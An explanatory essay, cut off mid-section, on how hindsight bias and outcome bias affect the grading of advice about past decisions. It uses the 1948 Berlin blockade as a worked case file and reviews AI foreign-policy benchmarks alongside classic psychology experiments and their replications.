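# Outcome bias and hindsight when grading advice on past decisions

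## Ways to grade advice about a decision already made

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think a result was more likely or easier to foresee than it seemed before it was known. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision higher or lower because of its result, when the result adds nothing to what the judge knows about the decision's quality. Psychologists have studied both for decades, mostly by giving people the same story with different endings and comparing their judgments.

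The two biases matter for a newer kind of test. Researchers who want to know whether an AI system gives sound advice in a crisis can hand it a crisis from the past and see what it recommends. The test runs like this:

1. The tester picks a past decision with a good documentary record and sets a cut-off date shortly before the leader decided.
2. The tester writes a case file, which describes the situation using only what people knew by that date.
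3. The adviser (a person or an AI system) reads the file and recommends a course of action, with reasons.
4. The grader (again a person or an AI system) scores the recommendation. The grader normally knows how the crisis ended.

A grader can score advice by whether it agrees with what the leader did. This is easy to check because the leader's choice is on record, but it assumes the leader was right. Under outcome grading, the adviser earns marks for picking the course that turned out well. Under process grading, the grader scores the adviser's reasoning, regardless of what the leader chose or how it turned out. The grader checks whether the adviser used the evidence in the file, weighed other options, put sensible odds on what might happen and kept the goal in view.

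### Berlin, June and July 1948

The Berlin blockade shows how far these scores can diverge. After the Second World War the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied a zone of Germany and a sector of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. On 24 June 1948, during a dispute over a new currency, the Soviets stopped all surface traffic from the west into the city. About two million Germans lived in the western sectors. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, warned Washington that their suffering would become serious within two or three weeks.

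According to *The Formative Years*, an official U.S. Department of Defense history, senior officials met on 27 June in the office of Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, and discussed three options. They could withdraw at a suitable moment, probably around September. They could stay by all possible means, with armed supply convoys as a last resort. Or they could take a firm but unprovocative stand and negotiate, which depended on supplying the city by air in the meantime. Nobody at the meeting treated the airlift as a solution in itself.

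Few people openly supported withdrawal. Royall thought it would drag matters out and settle nothing. Robert Lovett, the Under Secretary of State, came closest to defending it. He described the choice as one between facing a war and losing a little prestige for the sake of peace, but conceded that leaving could be "a tremendous setback". The participants ruled out an immediate withdrawal. Lewis Douglas (1948), the American ambassador in London, reported that Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, believed abandoning Berlin would mean losing western Europe.

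Clay wanted to send the convoy and, because the Soviets were blaming the closure on technical difficulties, he proposed in a telegram of 10 July to name a date and give the trucks their own bridging equipment. He admitted an inherent risk, because once the convoy crossed the border it would be committed to going on, but he was convinced that it would get through. His political adviser, Robert Murphy, thought it was no more likely to start a war than staying in the city was. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, reported on 28 July that they did not recommend a convoy, because it risked a war for which the United States was not prepared. They would plan a convoy only in case every other solution failed, and they doubted that it would work even against purely passive obstruction.

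Most of the people who had to run or pay for the airlift expected it to fall short. Royall doubted that it could last more than 30 to 60 days. Forrestal expected the weather to make flying hazardous and unreliable by mid-October. According to PBS, the city needed some 4,500 tons a day and the first day's flights brought 80. Clay told a reporter that supplying the civilians this way was "absolutely impossible". General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, objected that a bigger airlift would tie up most of his transport planes in Europe, where he could easily lose them if war broke out. But Bevin told Douglas that time was on the West's side and that the airlift would go on surprising the Soviets and wearing them down.

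President Truman temporarily settled the matter at a National Security Council meeting on 22 July. The council agreed to add 75 large C-54 transports and build a new airfield in Berlin, according to a footnote to the Office of the Historian's *Record of Teletype Conference* (1948). By then Clay had changed his view too. He thought a convoy's chances had dropped considerably in three weeks, put the chance of war at one in four, and told the council to try everything else first.

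The airlift succeeded. The Soviets never made a serious attempt to stop the planes, though in September, after talks collapsed, Truman wrote in his diary that he felt war was very close. In October the Joint Chiefs judged that, on purely technical grounds, the flights could continue indefinitely if the Soviets left them alone. Moscow lifted the blockade on 11 May 1949. According to State Department historians quoted in History Skills' *Historical sources on the Berlin Blockade*, an Allied counter-blockade had also put pressure on Moscow by causing severe shortages in eastern Germany. Aircraft accidents during the airlift killed 71 British, American and Australian people and 15 German civilians, according to the encyclopedia article *Berlin Blockade*.

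Retellings tend to simplify this. *Berlin Airlift*, a short web history, describes Truman hearing his advisers dismiss the airlift on 28 June and declaring "We stay in Berlin. Period." It treats the decision as final. In the U.S. Department of Defense history, he says much the same but calls the decision tentative as the meeting breaks up. The next day he explained that he meant staying "as long as possible". The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Secretary of State George Marshall announced on 30 June that the country would remain and make maximum use of air transport, but the president's advisers went on arguing for three more weeks. A tester who relied on the simplified version would misstate what the leader had decided by the end of June. The cut-off date matters for the same reason, since a file that stops on 27 June poses a different problem from one that stops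 on 21 July, when planes had been flying for almost a month.

Suppose two advisers get the file that stops on 21 July. One recommends a bigger airlift, arguing that the Soviets are weak and will give up within days. It gets full marks for agreeing with Truman and full marks under outcome grading for picking the course that worked, although nothing in the file supports its reason and the blockade lasted more than nine months longer. The other recommends a convoy, states the risk of war, explains why it thinks the convoy would add little to that risk, and names the signs that should make the trucks turn back. This adviser did better work, but it gets no marks for agreement or under outcome grading.

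Grading by agreement with the leader and grading by outcome give the same marks here because Truman's choice happened to succeed. If fog had closed the Berlin airfields for most of December and the city had run out of coal, the same advice to use an airlift would still have agreed with Truman's choice but would have failed under outcome grading.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Decision analysts have long regarded it as elementary that a decision should be judged as a bet, by the stakes and the odds when someone made it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet".

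For a rough calculation, suppose that the chance of war was one in four, as Clay estimated, and that the convoy itself would have caused the war. Let *G* be the gain from a convoy that gets through and *L* the loss from a war, both compared with continuing the airlift. The convoy is worth sending only if ¾*G* is greater than ¼*L*, which means the loss from a war must be less than three times the gain from an open road. Hardly anyone would accept that about a war with the Soviet Union. Yet on these assumptions the convoy would get through peacefully three times out of four, and each time a grader who judged by results would praise the advice to send it.

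Clay argued in his telegram that war would come only if Moscow already had a fixed plan for one, in which case leaving Berlin would not prevent it. If he was right, most of the one-in-four risk would exist whatever the Americans did, and only the extra risk from the convoy should count against it. If the convoy raised the chance of war from 24 to 25 per cent, it would be worth sending as long as a war was less than 75 times as bad as an open road was good. Lovett, however, worried that the Soviets might be undecided and might take an armed convoy for an act of aggression. The decision therefore depended mainly on whether the convoy would change Moscow's mind. A grader can check how well an adviser handled that question using only evidence from July 1948 or earlier. The outcome is little help, because no convoy set out.

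What a grader may fairly infer from an ending depends on who knew what. Baron and Hershey divide the information about possible outcomes and their probabilities into three classes:

- **Actor information** is known only to the decision-maker, at the time of the decision. In March 1948 Clay cabled Washington that he felt "a subtle change in Soviet attitudes which I cannot define" and admitted that he had no data to support it. Whatever he had noticed in the Soviet officials he dealt with, no later reader can examine it.
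- **Judge information** is known only to the person who evaluates the decision afterwards. That the Soviets left the planes alone and gave up in May 1949 belongs here.
- **Joint information** is known to both. Royall's 30 to 60 days, the tonnage figures and the Joint Chiefs' objections are in the archives now and were on officials' desks then.

Baron and Hershey hold that information which arrives after a decision has no direct bearing on the decision's quality, though it can have an indirect one. A judge who does not know what odds the decision-maker saw may reasonably take a disaster as a hint that the odds looked bad at the time. To isolate bias, they gave their subjects everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, plus the outcome. The subjects did not have to guess what the decision-maker knew, so any effect of the outcome on their ratings was an error.

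A grader who has read the same case file as the adviser knows nearly everything the adviser had to go on. (An AI adviser may also remember the outcome from its training data, which is a separate problem.) The grader knows much less about what the leader had to go on. Truman had talked to these people for weeks, and some of what officials told one another has left no trace. The historians found no record, for example, of a meeting on 8 September between Marshall, Forrestal and the Joint Chiefs. When an adviser disagrees with Truman, the grader often cannot tell whether the adviser reasoned badly or the file lacked something Truman knew. This is a serious weakness of scoring advice by its agreement with the leader, even when the leader was wise.

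### How researchers evaluate AI advice on foreign policy now

Few evaluations of AI in foreign policy have been published. For *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 records dated from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and kept 12. Five of the 12 concern real-world statecraft, for example how language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) behave in wargames. The other seven use games such as *Diplomacy* and *Civilization* as stand-ins. The true number is somewhat higher, since at least one relevant benchmark they cite is not among the 12 and governments may run classified tests, but even ten times as many would be very few.

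They think the domain is part of the reason. States hide their preferences, nobody can observe what would have happened under another policy, and governments pursue several goals at once, so defining success is "partly a political act". They recommend checking the steps of an AI system's work rather than trying to verify outcomes afterwards. For a system that drafts policy options, they suggest grading coverage of trade-offs, legal feasibility, inclusion of non-escalatory alternatives, and how well the options withstand critics assigned to attack them. A grader could apply all of these criteria to the Berlin file without knowing what happened in May 1949. They also ask for realistic cases with criteria for "both process and outcome quality", but they do not work out how to score outcome quality, and they do not grade any advice themselves.

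*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmark missing from their 12. It comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI. Experts wrote 400 short scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a state declares a border treaty void and must choose between accepting its neighbour's refusal to reopen the matter and rushing troops into the disputed area. The scenarios name only "Actor A" and "Actor B". The team substituted real countries to produce 66,473 questions, each with two or three fixed answers, and tested seven models, all now well out of date. Some models chose escalation significantly more often than others, and models often recommended milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. These results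 measure preferences. The team states that it has no ground truth and that international affairs often offer no objectively correct answer.

Neither work scores advice against historical results, and nor does the think tank's follow-up with Scale AI. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) drew 151 scenarios partly from scholarship on real crises, then generalized each one until it no longer described a particular case, which left no known outcome to grade against. They also asked eight models every question five times, and on escalation questions all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time. Someone who grades historical advice by asking a model for a single recommendation on Berlin may therefore be grading an answer that would change if the question were asked again.

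When researchers use history, they mostly compare models with what states did. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares language models' moves with the recorded behaviour of governments in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models predict votes in the UN Security Council. The paper's own experiment is closer to the case-file test, because the models must reason about a crisis from what people knew at each moment.

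*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) goes furthest in matching a single crisis. It has language models play out a simplified Cuban Missile Crisis and compares the results with the actual sequence of quarantine, private bargaining, mutual assurances and withdrawal of the missiles. In the simulation, 93 per cent of paths ended in de-escalation, as the real crisis did. This is decent evidence that the system can reproduce a famous story, but much weaker evidence of good judgment, because an adviser who had sound reasons in October 1962 for a different course would be marked wrong.

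## Creeping determinism: how a known outcome comes to seem likely

To grade advice on Berlin fairly, a grader who knows the airlift worked has to judge how likely success looked in July 1948. As part of his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Baruch Fischhoff tested whether people can make this kind of judgment. Earlier evidence that they could not was mostly anecdotal or indirect. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* came out in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted it as a classic in 2003.

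### One war, four endings

Fischhoff wanted events that students could reason about without knowing how they ended. One was Britain's war against the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in November 1814. The students read a passage of about 150 words from a history book. According to the passage, the Gurkhas had been raiding northern Bengal, and the British governor-general had decided to deal with them once and for all. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave and the terrain suited their tactics. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, and their troops suffered from heat and cold. All but one of the commanders had suffered minor defeats.

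The passage broke off there, and Fischhoff listed four possible endings below it. A "Before" group read nothing more. Four "After" groups each read one extra sentence, which presented one of the four endings as what had really happened. Fischhoff handed out the versions at random, so three of the four After groups read a false ending. Everyone then divided 100 per cent among the four endings according to how likely each one was in the light of the passage. These are the averages for the English-speaking students, with about 20 in each group:

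| Ending | Probability when no ending was reported | Probability when this ending was reported | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory (what really happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 |

Students rated every ending as more likely when they believed it, including the false ones, though they had all read the same 150 words. If only the rating for British victory had risen, the After students might simply have noticed that the facts favored it.

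Fischhoff repeated the Gurkha war experiment with Hebrew-speaking students, and ran similar experiments on a 1967 near-riot in Atlanta (two experiments) and two psychotherapy cases. Together these gave 24 comparisons between a Before group and an After group. The After group rated the reported ending as more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 points, and 22 of the differences were statistically significant on their own.

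The rise for British victory was the largest of the 24, so it overstates the usual size of the effect. Fischhoff printed figures for four of the six runs, and the rises in those four average 13.5 points. By subtraction, the rises in the other two runs, including the Hebrew-speaking Gurkha group, must have averaged only about 5.4 points.

He called the effect creeping determinism, the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been *relatively* inevitable. Only 2.1 per cent of After students gave the reported ending a probability of 100 per cent, and most thought that things could still have gone differently. On average, knowing the ending roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the odds grew by a larger factor when the ending had seemed unlikely beforehand. The airlift's success was an outcome of this kind, since few of the officials in charge had expected it.

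The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the passage had mattered to the ending. One fact was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students who read no ending rated it 4.28. Those who read that the British won rated it 5.78, presumably because it now looked like the turning point, and those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11. Other shifts are harder to explain. Students who read no ending gave the Gurkhas' small numbers the highest rating of any fact, 6.00. Students who believed the British had won rated this only 4.44, though being outnumbered is an obvious reason to lose a war.

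A grader judging an adviser's process has to decide whether the adviser picked out the facts that mattered. This is harder when the grader knows the outcome, because that knowledge changes which facts seem to have mattered.

### Trying to set the outcome aside

This does not prove that the After students made a mistake. Fischhoff accepted that people can learn from an outcome, and a later section covers when they do. A student who hears that the Gurkhas won may reasonably conclude that mountain warfare was harder on the British than it sounded, but would be wrong to think that this had been clear beforehand. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), his retrospective on the field, Fischhoff likewise writes that the bias arises when people do not realize how much an event has changed their view of the world.

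His second experiment tested for that. Eighty students read the same passages, each with an ending attached, and Fischhoff told them to answer as if they did not know what had happened. They still rated the reported ending as more likely than the Before groups did in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, which was not significantly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. Their ratings of which facts mattered also followed the reported endings.

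The Gurkha war gave by far the weakest result. Students who tried to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8 per cent, against 29.4 per cent in the Before group. For two of the other three endings, students gave slightly lower probabilities than the Before group did. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except sampling error, and the overall effect came from the other three events. The comparison is also flawed in design, because he reused the Before groups from the first experiment.

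In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who had not known the ending, had answered. Only some of the guessers knew the ending themselves. Those who knew it guessed higher in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average.

This experiment is the closest to what a grader does, because a grader has to judge what someone with only the case file could have expected. Suppose an adviser reads the file that ends on 21 July 1948 and gives the airlift a 35 per cent chance of lasting the winter. A grader who did not know the outcome might also have said 35 per cent. If knowing the outcome raises the grader's idea of a sensible estimate by nine points, to 44, the adviser seems too pessimistic and loses marks for a forecast the grader might have made too.

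### Remembered forecasts of Nixon's trips

People also misremember their own forecasts. In early 1972, before President Nixon visited China and then the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974). The outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the Americans and Soviets agreeing to a joint space programme. After the trips, they asked the same students, without warning, to write down their original probabilities again. Students who could not remember a number were told to give the one they would have given at the time. Finally, the students marked which events they thought had happened.

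About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The effect seemed to grow with time, from 67 per cent of students after two weeks to 84 per cent after three to six months, though the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. For events the students thought had not happened, only 57 per cent showed the expected error of remembering lower probabilities than they had given, and that could easily be chance.

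Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the typical remembered values. By these lines, a student who had originally given an event a 20 per cent chance remembered giving it roughly 61 per cent if they thought it had happened, and roughly 20 per cent if not.

The study has weaknesses. Only 53 per cent of the original students were in class for the second round, and the researchers had to post questionnaires to the rest. The main test also counts how many students erred in the expected direction, which gives little indication of how large their errors were.

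Fischhoff and Beyth worried that people therefore lose track of how often events surprise them. Students believed that 10 per cent of the events they had called impossible had happened. But judging by the probabilities they remembered giving, there were hardly any such surprises, so they had no obvious reason to forecast differently next time. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence discusses the same experiment and says that intelligence analysts, too, rarely appear very surprised by the events they follow.

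### Three components

The Nixon students misremembered a number, while the Gurkha students misjudged a probability. Psychologists long treated these as one bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the field, separate three components:

- **Memory distortion** ("I said it would happen"): people misremember their own earlier judgment as closer to the outcome than it was.
- **Inevitability** ("It had to happen"): people believe that the situation was bound to lead to this outcome. Creeping determinism belongs here.
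- **Foreseeability** ("I knew it would happen"): people believe that they could have predicted it themselves.

The three components can occur separately. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in their overview *Hindsight Bias*, cite a study in which people saw the outcome of Leipzig's bid for the Olympic Games as both inevitable and unforeseeable. Those beliefs are consistent if the causes were strong but hidden. Roese and Vohs arrange the components in levels, with memory distortion at the bottom and foreseeability at the top, but admit that the experimental support for this is sparse.

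Memory distortion is the smallest problem for a grader, because someone who first reads about Berlin in a book that also gives the ending never made a forecast to misremember. Inevitability affects the grader's view of the odds, and foreseeability affects how much the grader blames the adviser. A grader who thinks the Soviets were bound to give up will mark an adviser down for doubting it, and one who also thinks anybody could have seen it coming will mark the adviser down further.

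Self-interest mainly affects judgments of foreseeability, and it can raise or lower them. People who were responsible for preventing a failure tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, which excuses them. Bystanders instead take credit for having known. In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu showed more hindsight bias than his opponents after he lost Israel's 1999 election. Graders are bystanders to the decisions they mark, so on this account they should tend to claim that they knew the outcome in advance.

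People also misjudge *when* an outcome became clear. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009) in which people repeatedly estimated the chances of an ending as a short sequence of events unfolded, then tried to recreate those estimates once they knew the ending. They got the shape of the curve right, including how fast their confidence had grown, but placed the whole curve too early. The sequences lasted less than a minute, so the result is only weak evidence about a crisis that lasted most of a year. But a grader could easily make the same error about Berlin. The Joint Chiefs concluded only in October that the flights could go on indefinitely, and a grader who assumes this was known in July will be unfair to anyone who advised on the July file.

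### Why it happens

Fischhoff's preferred explanation was that as soon as people hear an outcome, they combine it with everything else they know about the event into a coherent whole. They do this so quickly and naturally that they do not notice it, which would explain why they cannot undo it when asked. He also compared hindsight to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the places where someone coming in might have got lost.

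Later researchers call this sense-making. If they are right, better explanations should produce more bias, and there is decent evidence that they do. According to Roese and Vohs, hindsight bias is larger when an outcome has a straightforward causal explanation. A surprising outcome can also increase it, but only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. In one experiment, people who saw a computer animation of a road accident showed more than twice as much hindsight bias as people who got the same facts as text and a diagram. The airlift is easy to make into a good story, with a besieged city, a hard winter and an opponent who gives way. A grader who has read a lively account of it may therefore show more hindsight bias than one who has read a dull chronology.

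Anchoring is a simpler explanation. People start from a number already in their heads and adjust it, usually by too little. Someone judging a past event may start at 100 per cent, because the event happened, and then look for reasons to lower the figure. Fischhoff and Beyth used a version of this idea to explain the Nixon forecasts. In their account, the students tried to recall what they had thought in February by starting from what they thought now, and adjusted too little. This fits the second Gurkha experiment fairly well, where the instruction to ignore the ending reduced the average rise by only a point or two.

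In knowledge updating, learning an outcome strengthens a person's memory of whatever they already knew that fits it. When they later try to reconstruct their original judgment, they recall that information more readily than the rest, which biases the reconstruction toward the outcome. In a study by Carli (1999), which Roese and Vohs summarize, people read about a romantic encounter, and some also read that it ended in rape. A week later, those who had read that ending misremembered details of the encounter in ways that fitted the rape.

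Anchoring and updating are hard to tell apart when a person has just heard the answer, because both predict a drift towards it. To separate them, Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) had people estimate values for a set of objects and then showed some of them the true values of other objects of the same kind. Hindsight bias still appeared, as people remembered their old estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. They had no reported answer to anchor on, so they must have revised what they knew about the whole domain. Their estimates for new objects also improved. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) is a conceptual replication of this finding, meaning that it tested the same idea without copying the original procedure exactly.

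The 2023 result supports a more forgiving view of hindsight bias as a by-product of learning, which Blank and colleagues attribute to Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer among others. On this view, people usefully update what they know and do not keep the old version because keeping it would be a burden. That may well be right, but a grader needs the old version. The view also suggests that a grader who has studied how other Cold War crises ended may bring hindsight to the Berlin file without knowing how Berlin ended. Nobody seems to have tested this with crises, which are very different from numerical estimates.

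These explanations can all be true at once. Blank and colleagues concluded in 2007 that no single theory explained all the findings, probably because several processes produce the effect.

### How well it replicates, and how large it is

Fischhoff's groups were small, and psychologists have since had trouble reproducing the results of many well-known experiments from that era. The FORRT atlas, an online catalogue of replication studies, lists one successful replication of *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* and two failed ones.

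In the successful replication, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment, in which people try to ignore the ending, with 890 participants. The average effect was *d* = 0.60, where *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. An effect of this size means that a randomly chosen person who knows the ending will give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who does not about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. They also replicated a related experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40.

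Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same second experiment with 431 people in Brazil, following a plan they had registered in advance. They found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and those who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, which was not part of the plan, they found a small effect of 0.12. Their 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided around 0.12, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

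The third entry is Pinto (2024), *Replication and extension of Fischhoff (1975)*, which the atlas records as a failure. It probably reports the same project as Seda and colleagues. Both combined the replication with a study of depressive symptoms, and the sentence the atlas quotes for Pinto's result is almost word for word the one in Seda and colleagues' abstract. If so, there was one successful replication and one failed one, and the successful one had about twice as many participants.

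Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants evenly into five groups, as in Fischhoff's design, each group had about 86 people. Chance would then shift a measured effect by around 0.15 in either direction, so the study would be very unlikely to miss an effect of 0.60. Translation, the choice of passage or how carefully people read online might all have contributed, but these are guesses.

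The wider literature strongly suggests that hindsight bias is real. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39, with a confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) had earlier combined 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found a correlation of 0.17, which they call small. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. However, journals are more likely to publish positive results, and only 12 of the 95 studies in the 2004 meta-analysis were unpublished, so the true average may be somewhat lower.

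The effect is probably smaller still for case files. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the height of a building, than for real events and case histories, and larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Crises rarely end neutrally. A reasonable guess for a grader of historical advice is an effect somewhat under 0.39, but the results of the two direct replications are so far apart that the exact figure deserves little weight.

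An effect of that size would be hard to see in a single mark, because graders differ from one another by more than that. But hindsight shifts all their marks in the same direction. Averaging the marks of twenty graders cancels most of their individual differences but doesn't reduce the bias they share, so adding graders who all know the outcome makes the score more consistent without making it fairer.

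### Whether expertise protects

The evidence is mixed on whether hiring experts reduces hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less of it among people familiar with the task. Roese and Vohs report that Guilbault and colleagues, using a tighter definition of expertise, found no relation between expertise and the bias.

Roese and Vohs think that whether expertise protects against hindsight bias depends on feedback. In one experiment they consider especially rigorous, baseball players swung real bats at simulated pitches, predicted where each ball would land, saw where it went, and then tried to reproduce their original prediction. The experts showed less bias than the novices. A batter finds out within seconds whether a prediction was right, and does so thousands of times. Weather forecasters and chess players also get quick, clear feedback, while judges and political experts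 get little, and what they get is ambiguous. Someone who has spent a career studying the Cold War has had very little practice at predicting crises and being corrected, so there is little reason to expect their expertise to protect them. It could even increase the bias, because experts find it easy to explain why things turned out as they did, and people tend to mistake that ease for a sign that the outcome was predictable.

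Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, asked 52 novices and 49 forensic professionals to rate an offender's risk of reoffending from a written case. They found significant hindsight bias in the novices but not in the professionals. The professionals may have been biased too, because the study divided them among three conditions, with about 16 in each if the split was even. With groups that small, a bias of the average size that Guilbault and colleagues found would reach statistical significance only about one time in five.

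## Outcome bias: rating the same decision by how it turned out

A grader who avoided hindsight bias and judged the odds as they stood in July 1948 could still give better marks to the advice that worked. Baron and Hershey measured this with stories that differed only in their endings. They defined outcome bias as the average rating after a good ending minus the average after a bad one, so the difference would be zero without bias.

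They distinguish two routes by which an outcome can affect a rating:

- outcome → judged probability of that outcome → rating of the decision
- outcome → rating of the decision

Knowing the outcome can change a grader's rating by changing how likely success seems to have been, which is the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured. A grader who now thinks the airlift always had a good chance will also think better of the advice to rely on it. The outcome can also affect the rating directly, when the grader accepts that the airlift had, say, a 35 per cent chance of lasting the winter but still rates the advice higher than if the city had run out of coal.

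Baron and Hershey wanted to isolate the outcome's direct effect on ratings, so they told readers the probabilities. If readers know that 8 per cent of patients die in an operation, one death gives them no reason to change that figure, and any drop in their rating of the decision must have another cause. The method fails only if readers don't believe the stated probabilities, which Baron and Hershey admit is possible.

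### The bypass operation

In the first of five experiments, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died.

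Baron and Hershey set the risk of dying from the surgery at 8 per cent because pilot tests suggested that this made the decision look difficult. On life expectancy alone, surgery is the better choice. If a man who survives it can expect 15 more years, a 92 per cent chance of surviving gives him an average of 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without surgery. Someone who dreaded dying at 55 could still reasonably refuse.

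The students rated "the quality of thinking that went into it" from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). They gave the physician's decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in their ending, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70.

The students may have suspected that a physician knew more than the text said. That is less plausible when the patient makes the decision, and in those cases the average gap was smaller (0.48) but still clear.

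Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed a significant outcome bias. Four of the eight also said they had not taken outcomes into account, yet all four had rated successes higher on average, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a grader's claim to have ignored the outcome is weak evidence that they did.

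### Gambles, and the option not taken

Real medical decisions are rarely as simple as these, so readers may doubt that they have all the facts. Baron and Hershey's third experiment avoided this problem by using gambles on a roulette wheel, where the odds and payoffs are all there is to know. Forty students rated each choice on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300, worth $240 on average. Students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

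The students' ratings also depended on how the option the man turned down would have turned out. When he took the certain $200 and learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, they rated his decision 15.1. When he learned that it would have paid $300, they rated it 9.3, though he got $200 either way. Across all the gambles, ratings were 9.9 points higher after a win than after a loss, and 5.0 points higher when the rejected option had a bad result.

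Nobody knows what the Berlin convoy would have led to, but many people who read about the blockade form a firm opinion on it. A grader who feels sure the convoy would have started a war may rate the advice against sending it higher, much as the students gave higher ratings when the rejected gamble would have lost.

### Which arguments stand out

Baron and Hershey suspected that knowing the outcome of a decision draws attention to the arguments that fit it. If a patient dies in surgery, for example, the risk of death would seem a stronger objection to operating. In the second experiment, 41 students rated the medical decisions and then rated how much each argument for and against them should count. One argument was that the operation might kill the patient, which would be worse than ten more years of pain.

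When a physician had decided on surgery, students gave more weight to the arguments for it if the patient had lived. Their view of how bad ten more years of pain would be also shifted to fit the outcome. Baron and Hershey found neither shift when the patient had decided, or in cases about whether to order a diagnostic test, and they could not explain why. In the gambles, participants weighed arguments differently depending on the result of the chosen option, but not the result of the rejected one. Outcomes affected ratings of the decisions in all of these cases, so attention to different arguments can be only part of the explanation. Where the shift occurs, it makes the decision process harder to grade, in the same way as the shift Fischhoff found in the Gurkha experiment.

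### Trusting the decision-maker next time

A tester usually grades past advice to find out whether to trust the adviser in future. In the fourth experiment, 29 students predicted how competent each physician would be at later decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone else always performed the operation, so a death was not evidence about the physician's surgical skill. Baron and Hershey left out anyone who thought that outcomes should affect the prediction. The rest still gave physicians 3.4 points more, on average, after a good outcome. The effect was small, and in most pairs the two predictions were the same.

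Some of the students who defended the use of outcomes treated luck as a lasting trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Others relied on the general rule that bad results indicate bad decisions. That rule is often sensible, as a later section explains, but it did not apply to these cases, which were built to rule it out.

The fifth experiment used 111 students from Baron's own class on thinking and decision-making. Each imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and nobody knew the mix in the other. The classmate drew once from each deck and either won both times or lost both times. Before and after learning the results, the students indicated how much they would pay, or need to receive, to let the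 classmate choose again. After two wins, 18 of 56 students became more willing and one became less willing. After two losses, 5 of 55 became more willing and 20 became less willing.

For half of the students, the classmate who lost had chosen better. This classmate first drew a black card from the unknown deck and then switched, which was sensible because a black card suggests that the deck has more black cards than red. The classmate who won first drew a red card from the unknown deck, which was a reason to stay with it, but switched anyway. Students still became more willing to trust the winner.

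### A larger replication

Twenty students is a very small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, following a plan registered in advance. Each person read only one version of the story.

| Who chose surgery | Rating after success | Rating after death | Gap in 2023 | Gap in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
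| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.90 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

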